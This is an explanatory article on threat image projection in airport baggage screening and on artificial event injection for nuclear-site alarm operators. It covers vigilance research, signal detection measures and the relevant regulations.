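# Threat image projection and the injection of artificial events to test and sustain operators' vigilance

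## Why add artificial threats to a job where real ones almost never appear?

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats into the X-ray images that airport security officers inspect during normal work. When an officer reports one, a message on the screen reveals that it is not real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use the software because real threats rarely occur. Many countries require it by regulation, and airports also use the scores to identify officers who miss too many threats.

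Like screeners, the operators in a nuclear site's alarm station watch for an event that may never happen while they hold the job. They receive sensor alarms, use video to judge what caused them, and call the response force if needed. Whether artificial intrusions could help these operators, as artificial bombs are meant to help screeners, is largely a practical question. Machine learning complicates it by taking over part of the work of sorting alarms.

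### The screener and the alarm station operator

An airport screener looks at one X-ray image after another and either clears each tray or rejects it, usually for a hand search. Screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*), although times differ between airports and countries. The images are hard to read. Objects overlap and show through one another, and the contents of a bag follow no fixed pattern. Colours show the type of material, so many harmless things are the same colour as weapons. Some trays are nearly empty and need almost no search, while others are so crowded that screeners reject them simply because they cannot rule out a threat.

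*Alarm Communication and Display* (2013), a training module from Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that develops much of the physical security for nuclear sites, divides protection into detection, delay and response. When a sensor triggers, the alarm station operator receives the signal at a console with a camera view of the alarmed zone, and looks for the cause. If it is an unauthorised person, the operator calls the response force and describes the intruder and the location, while fences, walls and doors delay the intruder. Another Sandia module, *Introduction to Alarm Assessment* (Furgal, 2008), counts detection as complete only once somebody has assessed the alarm. On that definition, an intruder remains undetected if a sensor picks them up but the operator mistakes them for a deer.

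Judging whether an alarm signals a threat is hard. Two former operators described their work in detail for *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements* (Speed, 2019). They had to decide whether each alarm was planned (a scheduled test, for instance), a nuisance alarm, a false alarm or a threat. To decide, they drew on the weather, the time of year, the sensor's record and other activity at the site. One of them rated 78 of 85 items of information at the top two levels of importance. Two people are too few to support general claims, but the interviews explain why the decision can take so much knowledge. "False alarm" here has the meaning security engineers give it, an alarm that the equipment raises without any outside cause. They call an alarm with a harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind, a "nuisance alarm". Psychologists use "false alarm" for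 a person's mistaken report of a threat, which is the meaning that matters for scoring people.

The operator gets an alert, whereas the screener has no cue to which image deserves attention. Furgal's module puts the chance that a person watching cameras unaided will notice an intruder at only 0.1 to 0.2, a teaching figure given without data. According to the module, people assess well once a sensor has alerted them. But the alert loses much of its value when nearly every alarm has a harmless cause.

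### Rare threats and long watches

Prevalence is the share of inspected items or alarms that contain a threat. At US airports it is tiny. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2025) counted more than 2 billion carry-on items and 6,678 firearms in 2024, or about one firearm for every 300,000 items. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America can expect three or four cases per thousand women, a much higher rate that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* still treats as very low. Airport screeners find other prohibited items more often than firearms, which Donnelly and colleagues think makes the problem somewhat less severe.

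Alarm stations have no comparable public count, but the order of magnitude can be estimated. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) quotes regulatory guidance that sets the US design goal for a perimeter system at no more than one nuisance alarm and one equipment false alarm per zone per day. A hypothetical site with 50 zones could meet that goal and still send its operators 100 harmless alarms a day, or 36,500 in a year with no intruders.

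People are more likely to miss targets that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which cutting the prevalence of targets from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the share that were missed. Experience does not remove the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research found it in trained radiologists and TSA officers.

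Detection also worsens with time on watch, which is a separate problem. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines missed more and more signals as their watch went on, though they were well trained and had an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy on his simulated display fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). More than 75 years later, *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna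 and Smilek, 2026) still calls the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, and says that no single theory accounts for it.

It is uncertain how far the radar results apply to either job. In the classic experiments the signal was brief, so an observer could miss it through a moment's inattention. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, and an alarm station operator can replay recorded video from before and after the alarm. The rarity of threats is probably the more serious concern for both jobs, since a break restores a tired observer but doesn't make threats more common.

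Because real threats are rare, it is also hard to learn how good the operators are. TSA's figure of 6,678 firearms includes only those its officers found, so we can't tell from it how many got through. If an alarm station has had no intrusions in ten years, nobody can judge its staff by how they handled one.

The other is that operators get almost no feedback. A hand search soon shows whether a rejected bag was harmless, but a wrongly cleared bag leaves with its owner, and the screener is unlikely to learn of the mistake. A patrol that finds a fox at the fence reports back, but an operator who dismisses a real intruder as a fox may hear nothing until it is too late. Nearly all the correction operators receive is therefore for being too cautious. This may well make them slower to report threats, though the prevalence experiments show that rarity alone is enough to do so.

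### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to report

Scoring this kind of work requires separate measures of how well people can tell threats from harmless items and how readily they report a threat. Signal detection theory, the standard tool for this, assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a threat. Threats give more on average, but the amounts for threats and harmless items overlap, so the observer needs a cut-off, called the criterion, above which to report a threat.

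Take 100 invented bags, 20 of them with a threat inside, and two screeners who inspect all of them.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported (hits) | 16 | 18 |
| Threats missed | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless bags reported (false alarms) | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless bags cleared | 72 | 64 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.22 | −0.22 |

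The hit rate is the share of threats that the screener reports, 16 of 20 for A. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener reports as threats, 8 of 80 for A. Sensitivity is d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve. For A, d' is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. The criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a positive value means the screener demands more evidence than a neutral observer would.

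B has the higher hit rate but also sends twice as many harmless bags to a hand search, and the two are equally good at telling threats from harmless items, as measured by d'. A manager who rewarded only hits could raise everyone's hit rate by making people quicker to flag bags.

Even d' is imperfect for X-ray work. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, reanalysed a test in which 31 professional screeners received instructions to report threats more readily. Their d' fell, although only their willingness to report was supposed to have changed. A likely reason is that threats vary in difficulty, so the evidence from them spreads more widely than the evidence from harmless bags. A related measure, d_a, allows for this through a slope s, the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for threats:

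d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

In a second experiment, with 124 officers, s was about 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a calculated with that value alongside d'. In the table above, B would then score 2.15 and A 1.88, so the ranking of two employees can depend on the value assumed for s.

When targets become rare, both the hit rate and the false alarm rate fall, and people decide faster that nothing is there, which means their criterion has moved up. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues found that people also look at fewer objects and more often fail to recognise a target they have looked at directly, so the higher criterion cannot be the whole explanation.

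Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one pair of experimenters attributed it to a stricter criterion and another pair to a loss of sensitivity. The two are hard to separate, partly because many observers make hardly any false alarms. When their criterion tightens, only their hits can fall much, so their calculated sensitivity falls even though their actual sensitivity may not have changed. Klein and Feltmate also describe recent analyses that point to lapses, when the observer stops paying attention altogether. The right remedy depends on the cause. Artificial threats change what observers expect and also interrupt the task, so they might help both when the criterion has drifted because people expect nothing and when attention has lapsed.

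### What a filter changes

One obvious way to relieve alarm station operators is to show them fewer harmless alarms. A filter is a machine-learning model that decides which alarms reach the operator or how they are ranked. *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, by Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues (2018), describes how this could work. When a sensor triggers, the video goes to the model before any person sees it. If the model classifies the alarm as harmless with high confidence, the system logs it without displaying it. If confidence is lower, the operator may see the alarm together with the model's best guess. If the model classifies the alarm as an intrusion with high confidence, the operator gets an alert. An early version sorted clips of a fence line into "person" and "background" with about 93 percent accuracy. That figure counts both kinds of error equally, although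 labelling a person as background means missing an intrusion, which is much worse than labelling a harmless clip as a person, which takes a minute of the operator's time.

Sandia has since been developing an algorithm that combines data from several commercial sensors. Russell's plan reports that it improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms in every completed trial. After seeing results in July 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for an assessment of the algorithm's weaknesses, which Sandia scheduled for the 2026 fiscal year. In September 2025 most of the code was still in development.

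A filter that removed 95 percent of the harmless alarms at the imaginary 50-zone site would cut the number operators see from 100 a day to about five. Those five would tend to be the difficult ones, because a filter removes easy cases best, and the hours between them would be quieter. The filter would also introduce a new kind of error. Suppose it passes on 95 of every 100 real intrusions that set off a sensor, and operators recognise 90 percent of what they see. The site then catches about 86 of the 100. Operators would never see five of the others, and no test of the operators would reveal those misses, because they would still score 90 percent. The log would contain the five alarms among thousands of correctly discarded ones, but someone would need a reason to look for them.

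### Supplying the missing events

Because real threats are rare, injection adds artificial threats, alarms or intrusions to a live monitoring system, after someone has recorded what each one really is. The operator's response can then be scored as a hit or a miss, and the operator can learn the result within seconds. Injection also raises prevalence, which is how often threats appear. In one published study of screeners at work, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, TIP was set at 4 percent, or one artificial threat in every 25 images, compared with one firearm in about 300,000 items.

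The most familiar use of artificial threats is to keep operators alert, by giving them something to find often enough that they keep looking. Artificial threats can also measure operators' performance, because over months they build up a record of hits and misses that would take centuries to collect from real threats. In an alarm station where a model filters events before the operator sees them, they can also test the filter. If an event injected before the filter never reaches the operator's screen, the site has found one of the filter's misses without waiting for a real intruder. An event injected after the filter tests only the operator.

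The requirements for an artificial event depend on its purpose. To keep an operator alert, it may only need to appear often and look roughly realistic. To measure performance fairly, it must be about as hard to detect as a real threat. To test a filter, it must resemble a real intrusion in the data that the model processes, which people judge poorly by eye. An inserted figure that looks convincing on a monitor may carry traces of editing that no operator notices but that change how the model classifies it.

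## How does threat image projection work at an airport checkpoint?

At a passenger checkpoint, TIP software takes a stored X-ray image of an isolated gun, knife or bomb, called a fictional threat item, and merges it into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure at one European airport, where 728 screeners viewed 1,199,838 of these insertions between July 2015 and June 2019.

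### From the library to the record

Screeners at that airport rotated among four positions, usually about every 20 minutes. Whoever took over the X-ray machine logged in with a personal ID, which linked each response to an individual screener. Screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not when. EU rules forbid any sign that a threat image is about to be inserted, or has just been inserted, until the software shows its message.

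The software chooses a bag, a threat from the library and a position in the bag, all at random. It then has to make the threat look as if it had been scanned inside the bag. Where two objects overlap, the share of the X-ray beam that passes through both is roughly the share that passes through one multiplied by the share that passes through the other. If a bag lets 60 percent of the beam through at some point and a knife lets 30 percent through, a knife inside that bag should let through about 18 percent, and the software can darken the image to match. This calculation corrects only the shading, so a random position can still put a gun in a space that a solid object already fills.

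If the screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button and immediately learn whether the image contained an artificial threat. If it did, they have to analyse the image again with the threat removed, because nobody has judged the real bag yet. If it didn't, the bag goes to a hand search or a test for traces of explosive. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't respond to a projected image within a set time gets a message that they missed it.

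| What is in the image | Screener reports a threat | Screener reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A real bag with an artificial threat | Message: test image found. The system logs a hit, and the screener inspects the bag again without the threat | Message: test image missed. The system logs a miss |
| A real bag only | Message: no test image was present. Staff inspect the bag further | No message |

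*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which contains the EU's detailed aviation security rules, requires all three messages, plus a fourth when an insertion fails and the screener could see the failure. A message must not cover the image of the bag, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. After a hit or a miss, the artificial threat must also be shown, so a screener who missed it can see what it was.

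The empty cell in the table matters most for security. The software can identify only the threats it inserted, so a screener who clears a bag containing a real gun gets no message.

### A threat alone or a whole bag

The alternative to a fictional threat item is a combined threat image, a stored picture of a whole bag with a threat already inside. The software shows it between the pictures of real bags. This works only if the screener can't see the luggage, because no such bag exists. Hofer and Schwaninger gave this as the reason why cabin checkpoints used fictional threat items, while checked baggage screening, where operators often sit in a separate room, could use combined threat images. The EU regulation allows these images only where screeners can't see the bags entering the machine. It doesn't limit them to checked baggage, so a cabin checkpoint whose screeners work in another room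 could presumably use them too.

Whole-bag images can be much more realistic because someone can inspect each one before it enters the library and discard any that look wrong or are far too easy. With fictional threat items, nobody can check the final image beforehand because it is created only when the passenger's bag is in the machine. The same knife may be obvious in a half-empty tray and nearly invisible under a laptop.

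An image library can be closely controlled, as Hofer and Schwaninger's was for checked baggage. Police experts selected 64 homemade bombs from a large image database to represent the different types. The researchers combined each bomb with eight bags of varying difficulty, as rated by eight experienced screeners, and also included every bag without its bomb. This gives 64 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 images (the paper gives 1,028), half of them harmless. The 74 screeners first practised on images that weren't used for scoring.

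The harmless half of the library makes it possible to measure a false alarm rate. Those bags are known to contain no threat, so the system can count every threat reported in them as a false alarm, and the airport can then calculate sensitivity and criterion as well as the hit rate.

Fictional threat items measure only a screener's hit rate. Rejections of bags without an artificial threat can't all be counted as false alarms, because some real bags contain prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues point out that screeners also reject many bags for breaking the rules on liquids or electronics. Suppose a screener rejects 80 of 1,000 real bags. Fifty have a large bottle or a laptop that should have been taken out, two contain a knife, and the other 28 only looked suspicious. The log records 80 alarms without a test image, or 8 percent, although the screener mistook a harmless bag for a threat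 in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

Hofer and Schwaninger found a second problem with the cabin data. The reports left out bags that screeners had correctly cleared, so the total number of bags had to be estimated from the average insertion rate. They suggested recording real finds separately and subtracting them from the alarms. That would help, but the airport would also have to record why each of the other bags was rejected. Without those records, it is hard to interpret why the share of bags rejected without a test image ranged from 0 to 19 percent among 333 cabin screeners. Some screeners were surely much more cautious than others, but some may have worked at busier times or found more water bottles that passengers had forgotten to remove.

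### How often, and which threats

Airports generally insert fictional threat items into 1 to 4 percent of passenger bags, according to Buser and colleagues. The airport they studied used 2.9 percent, or about one bag in 34. A screener who inspected 100 bags during a turn at the machine would see about three artificial threats. If each bag independently had the same chance of containing one, about one such turn in 20 would have none.

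Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin baggage screeners saw one test image for every 50 bags. For checked baggage the rate was one in 30, but half of those test images were harmless, so an artificial bomb appeared only about once in 60 images. Two airports that report the same insertion rate may therefore show their screeners quite different numbers of artificial threats.

The airport in the 2025 study had two kinds of X-ray machine, one giving a single view of the bag and the other giving two. Each kind had its own library of about 1,000 images. The mix changed somewhat over the four years.

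| Type of threat | Single-view library | Dual-view library |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised explosive devices | 600 | 644–652 |
| Guns | 100–148 | 148–152 |
| Knives | 124–252 | 146–152 |
| Other prohibited items | 48–144 | 52 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000–1,008 |

Bombs make up at least 60 percent of both libraries, although screeners hardly ever find one in a real bag. The mix evidently reflects how much damage a missed item could do and how much practice screeners need to recognise it. An overall hit rate from these libraries is therefore mostly a hit rate for bombs.

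A library of 1,000 images contains only about 250 objects, because each threat appears in four images taken from different angles. The average screener faced 345 artificial threats in half a year, so that person would have seen each object between one and three times a year, depending on whether the two libraries shared objects. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images every year. At that minimum rate, and with the replaced images picked at random, about two thirds of the original images would remain after four years. Long-serving staff may come to recognise some of them, which would make their scores harder to interpret.

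For whole-bag images, the EU regulation requires the system and the size of its library to reasonably ensure that a screener does not see the same image again within 12 months. Purely random selection would make this very hard, because with a library of 1,024 images a screener would on average see the first repeat after about 40 test images. A system that tracked which images each screener had seen could avoid repeats with a far smaller library. Airports that used whole-bag images on explosive detection machines for checked baggage alone had until 1 September 2020 to comply.

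### From a US library to European and British rules

Airports were using TIP by 2005, although Hofer and Schwaninger still called it relatively new. The cabin screeners they studied worked with a standard library based on one from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was then generally available on TIP systems. The researchers thought the library was too easy because hit rates were so high that they could barely distinguish between the screeners' performance.

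In the European Union, point 12.5 of the annex to the 2015 regulation, which replaced one from 2010, sets out what a TIP system must be able to do. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, requires either type of test image, spread evenly across the bags and never in a fixed position. Airports must be able to adjust the percentage of bags that receive a test image, but point 12.5 doesn't specify that percentage, set a passing score or require any airport to install TIP. Buser and colleagues describe TIP as one of several measures that a country can include in its national security programme. Another is a minimum share of bags to search by hand.

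Under point 12.5, only authorised people may manage TIP, and an administrator is responsible for its settings. Screeners need a unique identifier to use a machine with TIP running, and the system has to keep each person's results for at least 12 months in a form that can be used for reports. TIP must not interfere with the normal working of the X-ray equipment. The national authority has to check regularly that the images are realistic and relevant and that the libraries are up to date. A separate Commission decision sets further requirements.

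The two most recent amendments to the regulation did not change any of this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed the certification of screeners and the routine testing of equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changed many rules, including those for explosive detection machines and sniffer dogs.

The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation after leaving the Union, and in January 2023 its rules on TIP still matched the European ones almost word for word. Most of the regulation has since been revoked. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations* (2026), every chapter of the annex except the one on staff had already gone, and the government had moved their content "where appropriate" into a Single Consolidated Direction to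 the industry. The department keeps this direction secret because it could help hostile actors get around security measures. The UK Parliament's *Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) will revoke the chapter on staff when they come into force on 25 January 2027. The department says the replacement rules largely keep the effect of the old ones, but outsiders can't check this for TIP.

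Some details of the British system are still public. The UK regulates TIP for cabin baggage under its National Aviation Security Programme. QinetiQ, a defence and security contractor that has supported the programme for more than 20 years, describes its role in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. It creates and manages the set of threat items from which other companies build their libraries. It reviews the finished images for quality and consistency on behalf of the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport, and sends both bodies a monthly analysis of TIP data from UK airports. The department publishes a list of approved libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software*, and tells operators to check with the manufacturer which library suits each type of machine.

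This gives the UK a common source of threats and a national overview of the results. But because the same company makes the items, reviews the libraries and analyses the scores, a flaw in the original items could affect many airports at once and go unnoticed when their results are compared.

### When a screener scores below the threshold

Airports and authorities often add up TIP results every six months. Buser and colleagues report that the EU requires additional training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. These screeners often also have to pass recertification before they can inspect bags again. Some airports also attach rewards or penalties to the scores. Because a screener's job can be at stake, the number of test images used to calculate each score matters a good deal.

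Since 1 January 2026, recertification for X-ray machine operators in the EU has consisted of a theory test or interview, a standardised test in interpreting X-ray images, and either a practical test or an evaluation of performance at work. The image test must include pictures of varying difficulty and every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. Screeners who don't recertify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their entitlement to do the work.

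These rules cover recertification in general and don't mention TIP scores. An authority might use TIP results as evidence of performance at work, but that evaluation has to cover all of a screener's duties, including any that don't involve X-ray images. TIP results can't replace the image test either, because random selection gives each screener different threats in different bags.

After retraining, a screener's cabin score can also rise even if the screener is no better at telling threats from harmless items. The score is only a hit rate, so the screener can raise the next half-year's figure simply by flagging more bags.

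## Does seeing artificial threats help people catch real ones?

TIP could help screeners catch real threats in three ways. If threats turn up regularly, screeners may expect them and report them on weaker evidence, which is a change in criterion. Screeners may also learn what unfamiliar bombs look like from the images they missed, which would improve their sensitivity. Finally, occasional feedback on what they found or missed may keep them interested and looking at the screen.

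A lower criterion makes screeners more willing to call a bag suspicious, which always leads to extra searches of harmless bags. Better sensitivity, the ability to tell threats from harmless items, doesn't require those extra searches and should last after the software is no longer used. If artificial threats help mostly by motivating screeners, the messages could lose their effect once screeners get used to them.

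### How rarity affects an ideal observer

Rarity alone can make a perfectly rational person miss nearly everything. Imagine an observer with a d' of 2 who makes as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss exactly as bad as a false alarm. This ideal observer reports a threat only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless bag. The best value of β is (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, takes this formula from the psychologist Donald Broadbent. The criterion and both rates follow from it:

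c = ln β / d'

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ converts a distance on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. At a prevalence of 3 percent, β is 0.97/0.03, or about 32, and c is 3.48/2 = 1.74. The hit rate is then Φ(1 − 1.74), or 23 percent.

| Prevalence | Criterion (c), equal costs | Threats caught | Harmless bags flagged | Threats caught if a miss is 100 times as bad | Harmless bags flagged if a miss is 100 times as bad |
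|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 3% | 1.74 | 23% | 0.3% | 94% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 44% | 1.6% |

The observer sees equally well at all three prevalences. Adding enough artificial threats to raise prevalence from 0.1 to 3 percent would increase the share of real threats caught from under 1 percent to 23 percent without improving the observer's eyesight or knowledge. This works only if the observer can't tell artificial threats from real ones before responding. The observer would also flag about 3,000 in every million harmless bags instead of 4.

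A missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. If it is 100 times as bad, the best β is a hundredth of its former value, and the ideal observer catches 44 percent of threats even at a prevalence of 0.1 percent. But the ratio is hard to choose, and the results depend heavily on it.

People move their criterion much less than they should according to the formula. In one of Reece's experiments, four students listened for slightly louder tones, which made up 1.2 percent of the tones they heard. The ideal β would have been about 82. On the first day the group's β was about 4 in the first 15 minutes and 9 in the last 15, with one jump to 63 in between. Reece warns that absolute values of β from such tasks aren't realistic and that only the changes are informative. Even so, the students were far more willing to report a signal than its rarity justified.

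Professional screeners also adjust to prevalence. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, gave 71 of them two one-hour tests, one with threats in half the images and one with threats in one image out of eight. Their hit rate and false alarm rate were both higher when threats were common. Although the screeners knew the prevalence in advance, their false alarm rate took time to adapt. After the first 20 minutes, it rose in the high-prevalence test and fell in the low-prevalence one, and their criterion for judging an image to contain a threat then stayed stable. People evidently have to see the threats before their expectations change, which is an argument for using TIP rather than just telling staff to be more alert.

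Buser interprets the difference between the two tests as a change in criterion, with sensitivity unaffected. This is plausible, since otherwise screeners would have to become better and faster when threats are rarer. But the tests don't independently show that sensitivity was unaffected, because Buser used the differences between them to estimate the slope s (0.65) in the sensitivity measure d_a. *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin images, more cautiously describes the effect of low prevalence as largely but not entirely a criterion shift.

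The early experiments that Reece reviews gave mixed results on whether managers could get the same effect by penalizing misses more heavily. When one experimenter imposed high penalties for both misses and false alarms, participants' criterion rose steeply during the session. Another found that payoffs made no significant difference to people who knew how often signals would occur. In a third experiment, one group gained ten points for a hit and lost ten for a miss, while another gained or lost one point, with a 25-dollar bonus promised for the highest score over eight sessions. The two groups performed almost identically, perhaps because the bonus was too unlikely to motivate anyone, as Reece suggests. These results may not apply to screeners whose jobs depend on their TIP scores, because they have a stronger incentive.

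### Adding artificial signals in the laboratory

Psychologists have been adding artificial signals to monotonous tasks since at least the early 1960s. In Wilkinson's 1964 experiment, which Reece describes, participants had to distinguish 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second ones. They worked for an hour a day on five days. Three of the sessions had no artificial signals and two had 40 each. Some groups heard artificial signals identical to the real ones and got full, partial or no information about their results. Another group heard longer artificial tones and got full information. Participants detected the real signals better when they were told their results.

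A later experiment addressed the question TIP raises much more directly. It gave 82 university students a two-hour monitoring task in which 2 percent of events were true signals. Some students also received artificial signals, amounting to 8 percent, that either looked exactly like the true ones or were clearly different, with or without immediate feedback. Identical artificial signals significantly improved detection of the true signals, which were scored separately. Feedback significantly changed the number of false alarms, presumably for the better, since the experimenter listed it among the things that can improve detection.

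Adding artificial signals identical to the real ones makes signals five times as common for a student who can't tell them apart, so the result fits a change in criterion. The evidence is only moderately strong because the analysis covered seven outcome measures, and with that many, a few effects can reach significance by chance.

Reece's second experiment tested whether artificial signals can stop people's performance from declining. Thirty students, in three groups of ten, watched a white line flash up every few seconds for an hour and pressed a button if it was 3.1 centimetres long instead of the usual 3.

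| Group | Real signals in each quarter of an hour | Artificial signals in each quarter of an hour | Hit rate over the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant signals | 4, 4, 4, 4 | none | Fell significantly |
| More real signals | 4, 4, 7, 10 | none | No significant change |
| More artificial signals | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | No significant change |

The artificial signal was a line 2 millimetres longer than the real one, and the students were supposed to ignore it. They had to look carefully to tell the two apart. Sensitivity hardly changed in any group. The response criterion, β, rose steadily in the group with constant signals but levelled off after the first half hour in the other two. Adding a few extra signals when people normally begin to slacken was apparently enough to hold the criterion steady.

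The experiment had little data per person. Each student saw only four real signals in a quarter of an hour, so a single miss lowered the detection rate by 25 percentage points. Reece also compared each group with itself over time and didn't test directly whether the groups differed. Two other experiments in the thesis suggest that artificial signals would sometimes have little decline to correct. Students who could recognise 90 percent of the signals beforehand showed no significant decline over an hour. In a tone-listening task that ran for five days, the decline had largely disappeared by the fourth day, even without any countermeasure.

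Artificial signals that don't resemble the target are a less promising tool. This is a concern for TIP because, as Riz à Porta and colleagues point out, visible artefacts can make inserted threats look unrealistic, which could reduce TIP's benefit. A screener who expects artificial threats to have a visible edge has less reason to expect a threat without one.

According to Reece's review, one experimenter found that a few dummy signals kept performance stable, while a large number made the decline worse. Airports that insert threats into 1 to 4 percent of bags may be in the useful range, but these experiments don't show what that range is for X-ray images.

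Sonar operators are a closer match to security staff than students are. They watch for rare signals that are weak or brief, usually without feedback on their performance. For *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) ran four experiments in which they injected artificial targets and told participants how they had done. Participants found targets markedly faster, and the advantage generally grew the longer they had been on watch. In a fifth experiment, trained sonar operators using prototype displays of an advanced system also benefited.

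The sonar experiments also help separate the possible causes. With injection and feedback, participants needed less evidence to report a target. They also detected targets more efficiently, which suggests that their sensitivity improved. They spent significantly more time looking at the display. According to Mackie and colleagues, the higher signal rate alone did not explain the improvement. False alarms increased modestly, but participants quickly recognised most of them as mistakes.

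This is the best evidence that artificial events can help trained people at a realistic console, but it leaves two questions open for security work. The experiments combined injection with feedback, so they don't show how much injection would achieve alone. They also mainly measured the time taken to detect a target. A sonar operator who is slow to detect a target may still report it, but a screener can't go back to a bag after clearing it, so it's unclear whether the same approach would help screeners miss fewer threats.

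Monitoring several cameras is even closer to alarm station work. *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), an account of the research reprinted by FMLink, reports that participants in simulated video surveillance failed to detect threats correctly about 45 percent of the time when only two appeared in two hours. It also reports that repeating the rare events lowered the error rate.

### Short bursts and feedback

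Artificial threats don't have to be shown all day to have an effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with many targets between longer blocks with few. Participants received feedback on each image in the short blocks and none in the long ones. They continued to report targets more readily in the long blocks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a recent meta-analysis, explains that participants used the short blocks to estimate how common targets were.

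An airport could do something similar by showing a few minutes of practice images at the start of each turn at the machine. These images wouldn't need to be merged with passengers' bags, so they could be realistic and carefully chosen. It is less clear how long the benefit would last. In an older experiment that Reece reviews, people who practised with signals in 18 percent of events detected more signals in the main session than people who practised with 2 percent. But performance declined most in the groups whose signal rate changed between practice and the main session. So a burst of frequent threats probably has to be repeated before people learn that threats are rarer in the rest of the shift.

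Even false feedback can change people's expectations. Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses, and the participants became readier to report targets and found more of them. A security service could hardly use this method, because staff would be learning from mistakes they hadn't made and would have good reason to distrust every later message. But the experiment shows that much of feedback's effect can come from changing what people expect, without teaching them what a target looks like.

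Whether feedback also works by motivating people is harder to say. Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate information from motivation. For half an hour, students watched two-digit numbers and pressed a key when the digits were equal or differed by one. Their five groups received different responses on the screen:

- nothing
- the word "Saved" after each key press
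- a neutral face after each key press
- a happy face for a hit and an angry one for a miss or false alarm
- the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" together with the response time

Among the 119 students in the analysis, only the group given detailed results responded faster than the group given no feedback. No kind of feedback affected accuracy, and a questionnaire after the task found no differences in motivation. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback helps by providing information.

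The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The "Saved" group was included to show whether the content of the feedback mattered or just the appearance of text, and the group given detailed results wasn't significantly faster than the "Saved" group. Everyone's accuracy improved during the half hour, so the task may have been too easy to reveal any benefit. The experiment also gave feedback on response times, which mainly helps people respond faster. Unlike TIP, it didn't show people what they had missed, which screeners need to know.

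*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting "catch trials", which are extra images with a known target, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which every image gets a second look. Double screening takes a lot of staff time, but it's a fair comparison, and an airport or a nuclear site should ask whether spending the money for artificial events on a second person would improve detection more.

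### How detection changes during a session with TIP

If regular artificial threats kept screeners fully alert, the screeners' hit rate should not fall during a session. Airports can check this because TIP records the time of every response. EU rules normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest, and researchers have used TIP data to study whether that limit is justified.

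Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed screening sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The hit rate fell by 2 percentage points during a session, but only when screeners were handling more than 5.4 images a minute. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss company that makes TIP software, adds that the drop began after about ten minutes and then steepened. Meuter and Lacherez had no false alarm rates, so they couldn't tell whether screeners' sensitivity or their criterion for reporting a threat had changed.

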